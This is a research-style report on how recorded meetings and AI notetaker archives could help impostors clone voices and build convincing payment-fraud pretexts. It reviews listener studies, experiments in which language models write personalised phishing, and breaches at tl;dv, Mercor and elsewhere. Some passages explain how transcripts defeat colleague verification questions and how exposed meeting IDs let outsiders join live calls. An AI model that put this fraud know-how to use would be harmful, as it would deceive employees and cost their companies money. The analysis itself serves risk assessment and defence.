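The recordings in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the sound of a scam call. The 22 participants judged 16 clips of the opening seconds of bank, tax, lottery and prize scams. Human speakers read half the clips and AI voices read the other half, with the same pauses and filler words in both. Participants were right 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. Most of them took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI.

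That reversal may reflect the recordings more than the listeners, because there were only two human readers and people reading scripted hesitations aloud can sound stiff. The experiment suggests that an "um" or a pause no longer shows that a caller is human, but it did not test whether staff would recognise a colleague, because the AI voices were stock voices that imitated nobody.

### Listeners who know the speaker

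A longtime colleague of the finance manager might notice a flaw in a clone of her voice that a stranger would miss, or might recognise her after two words and stop listening critically. The studies above can't settle this, because the speakers were strangers, stock voices or celebrities. Even with celebrities, listeners failed to name the speaker in 78% of the judgments Tang and Groh collected.

Barnekow and colleagues ran a better test by cloning the voice of a professor at their own faculty. They were worried about online teaching, where a student could record a lecturer much as one employee can record another. They surveyed 102 people, and on average only 37% could tell the real voice from the fake one. Gohsen and colleagues, who reviewed twelve listener studies, write that the participants knew this professor. Their review lists five of the twelve studies as finding accuracies between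 60% and 80%.

The 37% may be close to what guessing would produce. Participants chose from five answers: "real", "rather real", "rather fake", "fake" and "no idea". If both "fake" and "rather fake" counted as correct for a cloned clip, a person answering at random would have scored 40%, not 50%. In that case, knowing the professor gave participants no visible advantage, even against a clone made with 2021 methods.

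*Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot with 17 Mandarin-speaking listeners. The recorded speakers included two of the listeners' acquaintances and two strangers. Listeners judged pairs of real recordings correctly 92% of the time, and pairs with one real and one synthetic recording 85% of the time. Knowing the speaker made no significant difference to accuracy, but listeners responded faster to familiar voices (0.75 seconds against 0.85). They also gave familiar voices lower similarity ratings (3.56 against 3.93 out of seven), which Zhou and colleagues think shows closer attention to detail.

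Seventeen listeners are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from familiarity. The researchers also selected the synthetic versions with the best similarity scores and intonation, which an impostor speaking live couldn't do. This study and the professor survey had 119 listeners in total, which is thin evidence on a question so important to this kind of fraud, but it doesn't support the common assumption that a colleague would notice a cloned voice.

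Distraction is another difference between a laboratory and an office. Gohsen and colleagues played recordings of real and cloned newsreader voices to 30 people and varied their mental load with a simple memory task while they listened. The task generally didn't make them worse at spotting the clones. But the load was light, and unlike the pressure of a senior manager demanding a payment before noon.

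### Stage voice and meeting voice

Even if the extra hours of audio add little, meeting recordings might be better material for a voice clone than a keynote, because they show how someone talks to the people an impostor wants to fool rather than to a large audience.

The best-known case for this idea involves Wiz, a cloud security company. Its chief executive, Assaf Rappaport, told the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in October 2024 that dozens of employees had received a voice message in a clone of his voice, meant to get their login details. The staff weren't fooled. Rappaport said the attackers had made the clone from a conference talk, and that he sounds different on stage than at work because public speaking makes him anxious.

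Research on voices makes his explanation plausible. In *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review evidence going back to the 1940s and argue that nobody has a fixed voice that each recording reproduces. Speech changes with the setting, the speaker's mood, the listener and the microphone. In Tang and Groh's results for real speakers, listeners matched two segments of the same recording in 91% of judgments but two recordings from different occasions in only 69%. That 22-point drop is more than twice the ten-point drop from cloning. Part of it comes from differences in room and microphone, which also exist between a conference stage and a meeting.

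Machine measurements of PatientDesk's system show a similar effect. When Saygili and colleagues instructed the system to use a different speaking style, similarity to the plain version of the same voice fell from about 0.91 to between 0.64 and 0.80. A clone with the right voice can therefore still score well below a perfect match because of its delivery.

The Wiz case is weak evidence on its own. The account comes from the man whose voice the attackers copied, and staff at a security company have reason to distrust any voice message that asks for their login details. Dozens of people received the message, and one mistake might have been enough, so the clone didn't have to fool most of them.

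Public speech also includes podcasts and interviews, which are conversational and which Tang and Groh used to make their clones. If someone has talked for an hour on a podcast in roughly the way they talk at work, a recording of a private meeting may be no better as a sample. Private speech probably does make a better clone of people who, like Rappaport, speak noticeably differently on stage. Nobody has yet measured the difference by cloning the same people once from a talk and once from their meetings, then playing both clones to their colleagues.

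### Executives and everyone else

For a chief executive with talks and interviews online, the meeting archive adds little to what an impostor can already get. The public recordings contain far more than the half-minute an instant clone can use, and often the half-hour that ElevenLabs suggests. The archive could add a more natural manner and the familiar sound of a laptop microphone, but the evidence for both is indirect. If the executive's meeting recordings were deleted, an impostor could still make a clone, though it might be slightly less convincing to close colleagues.

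If no recording of the finance manager's voice is public, a clone may be possible only because of the meeting archive. Speaking rarely in meetings protects her very little, because two of the systems levelled off at 4 to 8 seconds of audio, about the length of a few sentences about a late invoice. Someone who says only "goodbye" is safer, since a clip under 2 seconds gave a clearly worse copy.

Between these two groups are many employees with a little public speech, such as a webinar, a wedding video or a voicemail greeting. How much the archive adds for them depends on whether an impostor can find that recording and match it to the right person, because an archive sorted by name removes the need to do either. No survey shows how many workers have no public audio, so the size of the most exposed group is unknown. Keeping one month of meetings instead of a year would barely change that group's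 risk of being cloned, because a single meeting usually contains more speech than an instant clone can use.

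## What transcripts and meeting details add beyond the voice

A caller using a finance manager's cloned voice still has to make a plausible request, phrased roughly as she would phrase it, at a time when she might really make it. Meeting transcripts and details can help with all three.

### Knowledge, manner and timing

Knowledge, such as which invoice is late and who has to approve it, is probably the most valuable of the three, because little of it appears on a company website. *Your meeting ended but the AI kept listening* (Corrons, 2026) lists pricing, supplier problems and cash flow among the things small businesses discuss on calls. Corrons, who works for the security company Gen, adds that many tools keep transcribing until the last person leaves. The frankest talk often starts after most people have said goodbye, when two or three stay to discuss which customer might leave or how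 big a discount they would really give.

Manner means a person's typical phrases, how they greet each colleague, and whether they explain a request or just make it. A recording is a better guide to manner than a transcript, which preserves the words but not the tone. Both show how the finance manager talks, but she may write differently, so an impostor planning an email would learn more from her old emails.

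Transcripts and meeting details can show timing, such as who is on leave, when the next supplier call takes place and which deadline is close. Much of this is in the meeting details alone, such as those exposed at the notetaker company tl;dv. A request that arrives when people expect it needs less explaining. But timing information goes out of date fastest. A transcript from March doesn't help work out who is away in June, whereas the person who approved payments in March probably still does.

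Text makes all of this much easier to find. Listening to two hundred half-hour meetings would take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. At ordinary speaking speed, their transcripts would contain about 900,000 words, which anyone could search for a supplier's name in seconds, or they could skip the search and read the assistant's summaries.

A thief can transcribe stolen recordings with speech recognition, so deleting transcripts but keeping the audio gives a company little protection against a patient thief. It helps more against someone who gets into an employee's account for an hour and has time to search text but not to download and process recordings.

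### The same request, made twice

Suppose an impostor posing as the finance manager asks an accounts clerk to pay a supplier's overdue invoice today, into a new bank account. In one version of the request, the impostor uses only public information: both employees' names and job titles, and a press release that mentions the supplier. In another, the impostor has also read the transcript of one project meeting where the team discussed the late invoice.

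| The clerk's doubt | Public facts only | After reading one meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Does this invoice exist? | Remains, because the impostor has to guess or stay vague | Mostly gone, because the supplier and amount match |
| Why is it urgent? | Remains | Mostly gone, because the clerk may know about the delay |
| Why is she asking me? | Partly answered by the clerk's job title | Gone, if the meeting mentioned who handles the payment |
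| Why has the bank account changed? | Remains | Remains |
| Is this really her? | Remains | Remains, but the clerk has less reason to ask |

Details from one meeting remove most of a clerk's doubts about the story, but none about the account or the caller's identity. This matters most where staff check identity only when something feels wrong, because a caller who knows those details gives the clerk less reason for suspicion. A clerk who confirms every change of bank account by calling a number already on file would stop the impostor with or without the details. Being specific is also a risk for the impostor, because the details may be out of date if, for example, the company paid the invoice yesterday.

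### Does personal detail make phishing work better?

Most of the evidence comes from phishing emails. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) cites an older study in which context from people's social networks raised the phishing success rate from 16% to 72%. Recent experiments that varied the amount of detail, or sent personalised emails to thousands of people, have found smaller gains.

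*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to meeting material. It asked 180 US workers for their employer, job title and responsibilities, the first name of a coworker, and a project the two shared. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails for each person, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants, who knew the emails were simulated, rated how convincing each one was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

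| Detail available to GPT-4o | Convincingness (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Plus name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Plus responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Plus coworker and shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Only the fullest level differed clearly from the lowest in how many people would open the link. That level added details that a project meeting contains and a public profile often lacks. Among people who wouldn't open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level to 28% at the fullest, while the share who would delete it, which doesn't warn anyone else, rose from 14% to 20%.

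Personal details helped when they were accurate. Of 329 comments about them, 109 were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One participant rejected a message about lesson plans because their job doesn't involve any. An impostor who relies on public sources often can't avoid such errors. When Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had language models write phishing emails from people's Instagram posts, each email contained between 17 and 50 names of people, places, organisations and the like. Only one or two details specific to the target came from the posts, and the models invented most of the rest. An impostor with a transcript would have less to invent, which may be the main advantage of transcripts over public information.

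Francia and colleagues measured what people said they would do. In the largest study of actual behaviour, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 7,741 university employees as part of the university's phishing training. Their software searched the web for each person's email address, built a profile from the results and wrote a personalised message, at a cost of about three cents each. The click rate was 10.0%, against about 4% for generic emails.

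The comparison overstates the effect of personalisation because everyone who received a personalised email had information about them online, while most people who received a generic one did not. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people who did have public information, and the click rates in those subgroups averaged about 6%. Among comparable people, personalisation therefore raised the click rate by roughly 70%, rather than nearly tripling it as the researchers report.

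People with the most public information clicked least often, at about 6%, compared with 12.1% for the middle group and 12.7% for those with the least. With long profiles, the models paraphrased more and kept fewer specific details. People with large public profiles may also be warier, although they responded to generic emails only slightly less often. A phishing researcher who spent seven minutes on each of 100 people, using the same kind of public sources, got clicks from 24.2% of them. Choosing the right fact seems to matter more than having many, so one relevant meeting could be more useful to an impostor than a whole archive fed to a model.

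*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found no such gap between people and machines. Among its 101 participants, the click rate was 12% for ordinary phishing emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% for AI emails that a person had adjusted. The rates were high partly because participants had signed up to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails. With only about 25 people in each group, the study was also too small to show whether the three personalised versions differ in effectiveness.

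These experiments all used email, and none used a real meeting transcript. Nobody has compared a pretext built from a company's own meetings with one built from its website, either in writing or on the telephone. Such a test would have to use real internal conversations to deceive real employees, which is why Francia and colleagues chose a survey. Their result, a difference of about eleven points between the barest and fullest versions, supports the idea that internal detail helps, but it doesn't show how much more a full transcript would add.

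### Writing and answering as someone else

Language models are worse at imitating a person's style than at reproducing facts. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models on 100 reviewers with especially consistent styles. For each reviewer, each model received three of that person's product reviews, each about 700 words long, and had to write a new one in the same style about another kind of product. Software trained to recognise authors then judged whether the new review was close enough to the samples to be by the same person. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed in 32.5% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5%, Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5%, and the other three never passed.

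Gemini did well largely by copying. With each of two sets of instructions, the researchers found about 700 exact sentence matches between its reviews and the samples, compared with 58 between different reviews by the same human authors. A forensic linguist would consider copied sentences a failure of imitation, but a clerk who recognises a colleague's stock phrase might find it reassuring.

Other results vary with the method. According to Gupta and Ishihara, Alperin and colleagues (2025) used a more strategic attack and fooled author-recognition software in up to 78% of attempts. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), models imitated ordinary people's news articles and emails better than their more informal forum posts and blogs. A payment request is short and formulaic, so there is less style to get wrong. Stronger models have also since replaced the ones used in these tests.

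Someone who knows the person may still notice that the tone is wrong. *IMPersona* (2025) describes a chat in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet posed as a specific person, used suitable abbreviations and reminisced about a Christmas party. The judge guessed that it was an AI because it was far too enthusiastic for that person.

Answering questions as someone else is a different skill, because the model has to predict what the person would say. In the best-known work, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, then gave a model each transcript and asked it to answer survey questions as that person. In the current version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched 69.4% of people's answers. A model given only demographic facts such as age and political views matched 60.4%,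 hardly better than choosing the most common answer every time (59.3%). When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 79.5% of their own earlier answers.

An interview transcript closed about half of the gap between guessing a person's answers from demographics and the person's own consistency in answering. It did not improve predictions of how people behaved in games with real money. The interviews ran to about 6,500 words and covered people's life stories and opinions. A finance manager who speaks for a quarter of a half-hour call says about 1,100 words, mostly about budgets. An impostor would need about six such calls to collect as much text. The calls would reveal little about her religion or childhood, but few payment requests depend on those details.

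Matching a person's survey answers is also not enough to pass for them. Brunet (2026) argues in *Identity from the Outside* that resemblance depends on who is judging, and that a stranger, a colleague and a spouse would each notice different things.

The closest evidence from meetings comes from software meant to stand in for an absent participant with that person's agreement. *Speak for Me* (Khan, Kirstein and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system on 137 recorded meetings in which four people played a team designing a remote control. The system built a profile of one participant from the first 60% of the meeting, then followed the rest turn by turn and decided when to speak and what to say. It made 52.2% of the points that the real participant went on to make, at about the right moment. A simpler system that worked from the running transcript made 26.1%, mainly because it stayed silent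 about half the time.

Much of what someone will say in a meeting is evidently predictable from what they have already said in it. But the meetings studied were role-played with tidy job descriptions, language models did most of the scoring, and the researchers did not test whether colleagues would mistake the system for the real person. In 45% of cases the system spoke but earned no credit, often because it raised a different point. A colleague might not notice, since people often raise unexpected points.

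### Questions only a colleague could answer

A common way to test a suspicious caller is to ask something only the real person would know. A clerk who doubts that a caller is the finance manager, for example, might ask what the team decided on Tuesday. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people check whether they are talking to an AI, has a category for questions about the other party's background, lived experience and past behaviour.

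A question meant to verify a colleague's identity works only if both colleagues know the answer and an outsider doesn't. Much of what remote colleagues both know comes from meetings, so the first question that comes to mind is likely to have its answer in a transcript. An impostor with the transcript open could find the answer in seconds during the call. The real colleague might have forgotten it after many other meetings and fail the test.

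Colleagues can still check a caller's identity by asking about something that happened away from any microphone, such as where the two had lunch, but a clerk who has met the finance manager only on calls may have no such question to ask. Many workers also don't know whether an AI notetaker has recorded them, which makes it hard to tell which conversations are safe to ask about. If a thief copied the archive once and no longer has access, questions about later meetings are safe. A thief who still has a working login can find the answers, along with any code word the team agreed on in a recorded call.

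## Breaches and exposures of recorded meetings

In the cases that became public in 2026, outsiders seldom got access to a complete meeting archive. At one company they could read a list of meetings, and at another they took data that may have included interview videos. For an impostor, the kind of material exposed matters more than the number of records.

### tl;dv's open list of meetings

tl;dv makes a notetaker bot that joins calls on Google Meet, Zoom and Microsoft Teams, and it has more than 2 million users. In January 2026 a security researcher who goes by BobDaHacker found that anyone with a tl;dv account, even a free one, could read records of other customers' meetings. BobDaHacker (2026), in *tl;dv (Too Lazy; Didn't Validate)*, counted 181,874 records belonging to 84,312 users at 35,003 email domains, including government bodies in 23 countries.

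The cause was missing tenant isolation, the separation that stops one customer of an online service from reading another's data. Such services commonly keep all their customers' data in one shared database and rely on software rules to separate it. tl;dv kept its list of meetings in Firestore, a database in Google's Firebase platform. Applications built on Firebase often let the user's browser query the database directly, so the only barrier is the security rules that the application's developers write. Google tells developers that these rules are among the most important parts of building an application.

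Such a rule can check that a person is logged in and that the record belongs to that person's account. tl;dv evidently checked both for most of its data, because the database refused BobDaHacker's requests for transcripts, recordings, videos, notes and several other collections. But any logged-in user could read every record in the meetings collection.

Developers often leave records unprotected. *900 Sites, 125 million accounts, 1 vulnerability* (Willison, 2024) describes a scan in which a security team found more than 124 million unprotected records across 900 applications. Only 24% of the site owners the team contacted released a fix.

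Each tl;dv record contained the email address of the meeting's creator, the platform, the times, whether recording was under way, and a conference ID. An outsider could learn from it who held a call and when. If the call was still in progress, the outsider could also get the address of the room from the conference ID.

### Walking into live calls

BobDaHacker used these IDs to join two calls. One was a Malaysian Ministry of Education presentation with more than 157 participants, where the tl;dv bot was already on the list. In the other, 21 students from an American university were sharing their screens while building an application.

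tl;dv replied that this happened in "a select few instances", and only because the organiser manually admitted someone with an unfamiliar name. That is a real obstacle, but apparently a weak one. Paubox, which sells secure email to healthcare organisations, summarised a report on the case by the trade publication Dark Reading. By that account, the researcher's attempts to join calls worked roughly 80% of the time. Two successful attempts can't produce a rate near 80%, so the researcher probably joined more calls than the two in the blog post. A host who is presenting to 157 people has little chance to ask who a latecomer is.

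BobDaHacker also reported that about 1,000 meetings were marked as recording at any given time. This seems inconsistent with the size of the collection, whose busiest month, July 2025, had 43,209 meetings. A thousand hour-long calls running at all times would reach that total in 43 hours. tl;dv may remove most records once a call ends, which would also explain why a service with 2 million users had only 181,874 of them. Or many records may have kept the "recording" status after the call was over. The figure is therefore better read as a count of records than as a count of live calls that someone could have joined, though if even a tenth were live, that would be about 100 calls.

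The live calls matter most for voice cloning in this case. tl;dv is right that the exposed data was "strictly limited to metadata", meaning meeting details and no content. But those details could lead to audio without anyone opening the archived recordings, because a stranger in a live call can record everyone who speaks, and a few seconds of speech are enough for an instant clone. Targeting one particular finance manager this way would be slow, because the manager would have to be in a recorded call at the time and the host would have to let the stranger in.

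### Public meetings that nobody was meant to find

tl;dv users can make a meeting public, so that anyone with the link can open it. The setting is off by default. BobDaHacker collected 27,334 meeting IDs and found that more than 1,000 of the meetings, about 4%, were public. They exposed the addresses of 715 invitees at 228 domains. Among them were a HubSpot sales call, meetings of Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, and a Brazilian conservation meeting with participants from the São Paulo state government and several international charities.

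If the same share held across the whole collection, about 6,700 meetings would have been public. That is a rough guess, since BobDaHacker did not say the IDs were chosen at random.

tl;dv says these users intentionally shared their meetings and that the content was designed to be open to anyone with the link. But most people who share a file by link expect only the recipients to have the link. The open collection let every tl;dv user find links that nobody had sent them. tl;dv partly concedes this, writing that "public" can mean different things to different users, and it plans to change how it presents the choice.

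BobDaHacker and tl;dv differ slightly on what a public meeting exposed. BobDaHacker describes private meetings as ones whose video and transcript outsiders can't see, which implies that outsiders could see both for public ones. tl;dv mentions only the transcript and AI notes. If the video was visible, outsiders would have had the participants' voices as well as what they said, so these thousand or so meetings were potentially the most useful material in the case for impersonation.

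### Six months or 24 hours

BobDaHacker and tl;dv agree that private recordings and transcripts were inaccessible, but disagree about how long the company left the meeting records open.

On January 28, 2026, BobDaHacker contacted Raphael Allstadt of tl;dv on LinkedIn and, at Allstadt's request, emailed the chief technology officer, who never answered. Allstadt replied within minutes and later offered reassurances. BobDaHacker told Allstadt that the flaw still worked on February 14 and was still not fixed on March 6 and July 22. The blog post followed on August 4. According to Paubox, Dark Reading reported that the flaw was still live that day.

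tl;dv says that there were two flaws. An outside testing firm found one during a routine test, at about the time of the researcher's report. The company fixed it, and the firm confirmed the fix months before August. The other was a different route to data in the same part of the system, which tl;dv says it closed within 24 hours of learning about it. The testing firm has signed a statement that supports this account. tl;dv offers it to customers and prospective customers on request.

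Both accounts could be true, because BobDaHacker could see that the records were still readable without knowing whether tl;dv had closed one route and left another open. Either way, outsiders could read the meeting records for up to six months after the report, possibly with a gap, and for an unknown time before it. tl;dv did not say in its reply whether anyone else had used either route.

The company is now removing Firebase from its systems altogether. Allan Bettarel, its chief technology officer, took responsibility for not keeping the researcher informed. During those six months, tl;dv's security page promised a response to security reports within 24 hours. It also showed six compliance badges, including one for SOC 2, a widely used security audit standard, so customers who relied on the badges would have had no warning.

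### Mercor's recorded interviews

The other large case of 2026 involved recorded interviews with candidates, not staff meetings. Mercor, a startup valued at $10 billion, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to help produce training data for AI companies. It uses AI to interview candidates, so a typical recording captures only one person's voice as they answer questions about their own work. Accounts of the breach mix facts the company confirmed with claims by the thieves and allegations by plaintiffs.

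Mercor (2026) confirmed that it was a victim of a supply-chain attack, in which attackers tamper with software that many companies use. The attackers had published altered versions of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects applications to AI services. These versions stole login credentials from any system that installed them. In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to the people affected, Mercor dated the intruder's access to March 24–30 and confirmed that the intruder had downloaded data.

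Mercor says the breach affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that it has no evidence of fraudulent use. The State of Indiana's public list of reported breaches gives a total of 21,677 people, or less than half a percent of the experts. The published copy of the letter has a blank where each recipient's version would name the stolen data. Mercor has confirmed a theft of personal information, but neither the letter nor its June statement mentions interview recordings.

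The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have much more: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents such as passports, according to the security monitoring service SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). SecurityWeek reported that the group was auctioning the material. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the samples Lapsus$ published appeared to include internal Slack messages and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the group's claims.

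The two videos, if real, show that the thieves had some recordings, but not that they had three terabytes of them. An extortion group has a strong incentive to exaggerate what it is selling.

Lisa Gill sued Mercor on April 1, claiming that it lacked multifactor authentication and had failed to encrypt sensitive data. Hausfeld, the law firm that published *Mercor Data Breach*, filed a complaint later that month that describes interview recordings and government identity documents and cites public reporting for the amounts. Much of that reporting goes back to Lapsus$, so the complaint does little to confirm the group's claim independently. An excerpt in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling* also lists facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers among the data allegedly stolen. Some of the suits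 also concern consent to recording. Mercor "strongly" disputes what it calls speculative claims.

### Where the 40,000 voice samples came from

The most repeated description of the breach is that thieves took four terabytes of voice samples from 40,000 people. It comes from *4TB of voice samples were just stolen from 40,000 AI contractors* (2026), a blog post by Oravys, which sells software for detecting synthetic voices. Oravys itself posted the link on the discussion site Hacker News on April 27. The blog post ends by offering breach victims a free analysis of three suspect recordings.

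The 40,000 figure predates the post. ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* reports that Gill's suit had already alleged that the breach exposed the data of more than 40,000 people. The article lists names, Social Security numbers and other sensitive information, but doesn't mention voices. Oravys attributes its figure to an index of the leaked sample, which may support it, but nobody has confirmed the figure.

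The four terabytes are not all voice samples. The thieves say that more than a quarter of the material is source code and the user database, and that the rest includes scanned documents. Oravys also makes smaller errors. It dates the group's leak-site post to April 4, but SecurityWeek had reported the listing days earlier, and Gill's April 1 lawsuit mentions the group's claim. In April 2026, it cited an FBI fraud total for the whole of 2026.

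None of this proves that there are few recordings. Nolan equates a terabyte with about 1,000 hours of video, so three terabytes would be about 3,000 hours, or four and a half minutes for each of 40,000 people. That is more than an instant clone can use. The official count of 21,677 people notified by Mercor covers only those whose information triggered a legal notice, and in many American states a voice recording alone would not trigger one. Lapsus$ showed two videos, and the number of stolen voices is unknown.

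### How the intruders got in

Accounts of the cause also conflict. Mercor blames LiteLLM. The SANS Internet Storm Center also ties the breach to LiteLLM, but reports that the intruders first got in with a stolen credential for Tailscale, which companies use to give staff private access to internal systems.

These could be two steps of the same break-in. The altered LiteLLM collected credentials, which could have included a Tailscale credential that someone then used to enter Mercor's systems over the following days. This would explain why the intruder had access for nearly a week although, as Nolan reports, developers removed the malicious code within hours of discovering it. Researchers attribute the LiteLLM attack to a group called TeamPCP, which they believe has begun working with Lapsus$, but nobody has publicly explained how Lapsus$ obtained the data.

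### What an impostor could do with an interview

Interview videos would be good material for impersonating a candidate. The candidate does most of the talking and the other voice is a machine's, so the speakers are easy to separate. A passport scan from the same file would give a thief proof of identity to go with the voice and face. Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* covers this risk from the breach. The obvious targets are banks and other companies that check identity remotely.

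The Mercor recordings would be less useful for deceiving an expert's colleagues. Many of the experts work in a profession outside Mercor, and a thief could learn from a résumé where they work. The thief could then call a doctor's hospital using the doctor's voice. But a job interview contains nothing about which invoice is late at the hospital or who approves payments there, so the recording would be about as useful as a podcast the doctor had appeared on.

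The Slack messages, if genuine, would help an impersonator by showing how people at Mercor talk to one another about current work. Mercor says the breach affected no employee data. That is hard to reconcile with stolen Slack messages, unless the company means only personnel records or the Slack samples were fake.

Mercor lost business because of the breach. Meta stopped working with the company after reviewing its security, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*.

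### Klue, Gong and other connected services

The intruders who breached Mercor exploited third-party software. Meeting archives have a similar weakness when customers link them to other products. A customer usually approves each link once, and the linked product then holds a digital key to the data. The key works without a password and, in most cases, without prompting the user again. Anyone who steals it can read whatever the customer allowed the product to read.

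An incident in June 2026 involving Klue and Gong included access through a connected service. Klue gathers information about its customers' competitors for their sales teams, and Gong records and analyses sales calls. Gong found no impact on call recordings.

That is somewhat reassuring, though it is the company's own finding. The danger depends mostly on how much the customer let the connected product read. If the product can see only the titles and dates of calls, a thief gets about as much as tl;dv's open list gave away, but if it can fetch transcripts, the thief gets the words of every call the product can access. Sales calls are full of names, prices and promised dates, which an impostor could use to pose as a company's account manager when contacting its customers.

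Each connection also adds a company whose security matters. A customer could examine Gong's security carefully and still be exposed by a weakness at Klue. Most customers have no easy way to see which colleagues approved a connection two years ago for a product that nobody uses any more.

### Stolen passwords, open links and wrong recipients

Most ways of losing meeting material don't require an attack on a vendor, and the simplest is a stolen password. SOCRadar, a cybercrime monitoring company, includes leaked notetaker logins among its examples of what can go wrong. It also cites a finding by the news site Cybernews that 51% of 52 major AI platforms had had corporate credentials stolen. That figure covers AI platforms in general, so it doesn't show how often criminals get into notetaker accounts. SOCRadar also has a commercial interest in the subject.

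Of the ways recorded meetings are exposed, a stolen login is the most useful to an impostor. It opens everything the account holder can see, usually the recordings, transcripts, summaries and guest lists together, and the thief can use the product's search box. Encryption doesn't help, because the service decrypts the files for anyone who logs in. To the vendor, the visits look like an employee reading old notes. They can continue until somebody notices, changes the password and ends the open sessions. If the employee opened a personal account without telling the company, the IT department cannot change the password or end the sessions.

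A compromised login exposes only what its owner can open, so a junior employee's login exposes far less than that of an administrator who can see every team's meetings.

Open links can also expose meetings, as tl;dv's public meetings showed, and they can lead outsiders to a call as well as a recording. 404 Media's *This Company Is Secretly Turning Your Zoom Calls Into AI Podcasts* describes how WebinarTV, which calls itself a search engine for webinars, scans the internet for Zoom links, records the calls and publishes them. WebinarTV claims to host more than 200,000 webinars. Some organisers learned that their calls had been recorded only when WebinarTV wrote to them to promote its services.

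WebinarTV says it takes only webinars, which are meant for large audiences. But 404 Media's *WebinarTV Secretly Scraped Zoom Meetings of Anonymous Recovery Programs* describes sessions whose participants had good reason to expect privacy. The published video of one, a meeting of nudists, showed every participant's face and name. Dorris, another person quoted, described letting people in one at a time from a Zoom waiting room and seeing no AI or transcription tool in the call. A waiting room evidently doesn't keep out someone the host has no reason to suspect, as the Malaysian ministry also found.

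A published video with names beside the faces gives an impostor much of what a separate audio file of each person who speaks would. Few of these sessions are likely to be internal budget calls, but they may leave people who had no public recordings with one they don't know about.

Finally, an assistant may send notes to the wrong people. SOCRadar describes an Otter transcript that went to an outside participant, and Clifford Chance describes remarks about a departed guest that spread in much the same way. The recipient is usually a supplier, an investor or a job candidate and is unlikely to impersonate anyone, so these leaks cause immediate embarrassment but carry little risk of fraud.

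The risk of exposure grows with the number of copies. If the notes from a budget call go automatically to three employees and the supplier, they sit in four mailboxes at two companies. Someone who breaks into the supplier's email can read about a late invoice without breaking into the notetaker, and deleting the original from the notetaker vendor's servers leaves all four copies in place. This kind of leak rarely makes the news, because the notes look like any other email. No one has published a count of how often it happens.

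The cases below are arranged by the material that outsiders could get.

| Material exposed | Case | Who could get it, and for how long | Use in impersonating a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting details | tl;dv's list of meetings | Any tl;dv user, for up to six months after the report and an unknown time before | Contacts and timing, but no voice |
| Live sound and video | tl;dv calls in progress | Any tl;dv user whom the host let in, while the call lasted | Voice and story, one call at a time |
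| Transcripts and notes, possibly video | tl;dv meetings that users had made public | Anyone with the link, or with an ID from the open list | High for the people in those meetings |
| Personal data; by the thieves' account also interview videos and identity documents | Mercor | Intruders, March 24–30; Lapsus$ then offered data for sale | Good for the voice if the videos are real, poor for workplace details |
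| Data reachable through a connected service | Klue and Gong | Whoever gained access through the connection | Gong found no impact on call recordings |
| Everything one user can open | Stolen notetaker logins | The thief, until someone changes the password and ends open sessions | High, since voice, words and details come together |
| Video, sometimes with names | WebinarTV | Anyone who visits the site, while the video is up | Voices of those who spoke |
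| Text of a single meeting | Transcripts sent to the wrong people | The recipients, and anyone who later gets into their email | Story without the voice |

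## Whether meeting material has been used to impersonate people

The exposures at tl;dv and Mercor showed that outsiders can get access to meeting material, but they did not show that anyone has used it for impersonation. The clearest evidence that criminals reuse recordings of people in meetings comes from a North Korean hacking group, which made the recordings itself.

### BlueNoroff's fake meetings

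Security researchers call the group BlueNoroff. It is part of the Lazarus Group, which works for the North Korean state, and its job is to steal money. In 2016 it tried to take $951 million from Bangladesh's central bank and got $81 million. Since then it has mainly targeted cryptocurrency.

In its current campaign, a target gets an invitation to a video call, often from the hijacked Telegram account of someone they know. The link opens a web page that imitates Zoom or Microsoft Teams, asks for camera access as a real meeting would, and sends the video to the attackers. The target sees other participants, but none of them is live. The attackers then use a false notice of a technical fault to persuade the target to install malware, which can steal the target's Telegram account. They can then message the target's contacts from that account and show them the target's face in the next fake meeting.

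The security company Arctic Wolf investigated one of these intrusions, at a North American cryptocurrency company, and found a server where the attackers kept their videos and pictures. Arctic Wolf's *BlueNoroff Uses ClickFix, Fileless PowerShell, and AI-Generated Fake Zoom Meetings* describes more than 950 files. That total counts some files twice, because it adds 740 files collected in March 2026 to 256 collected earlier, and the earlier folders were nearly identical to two of the later ones. A better estimate is about 740 different files.

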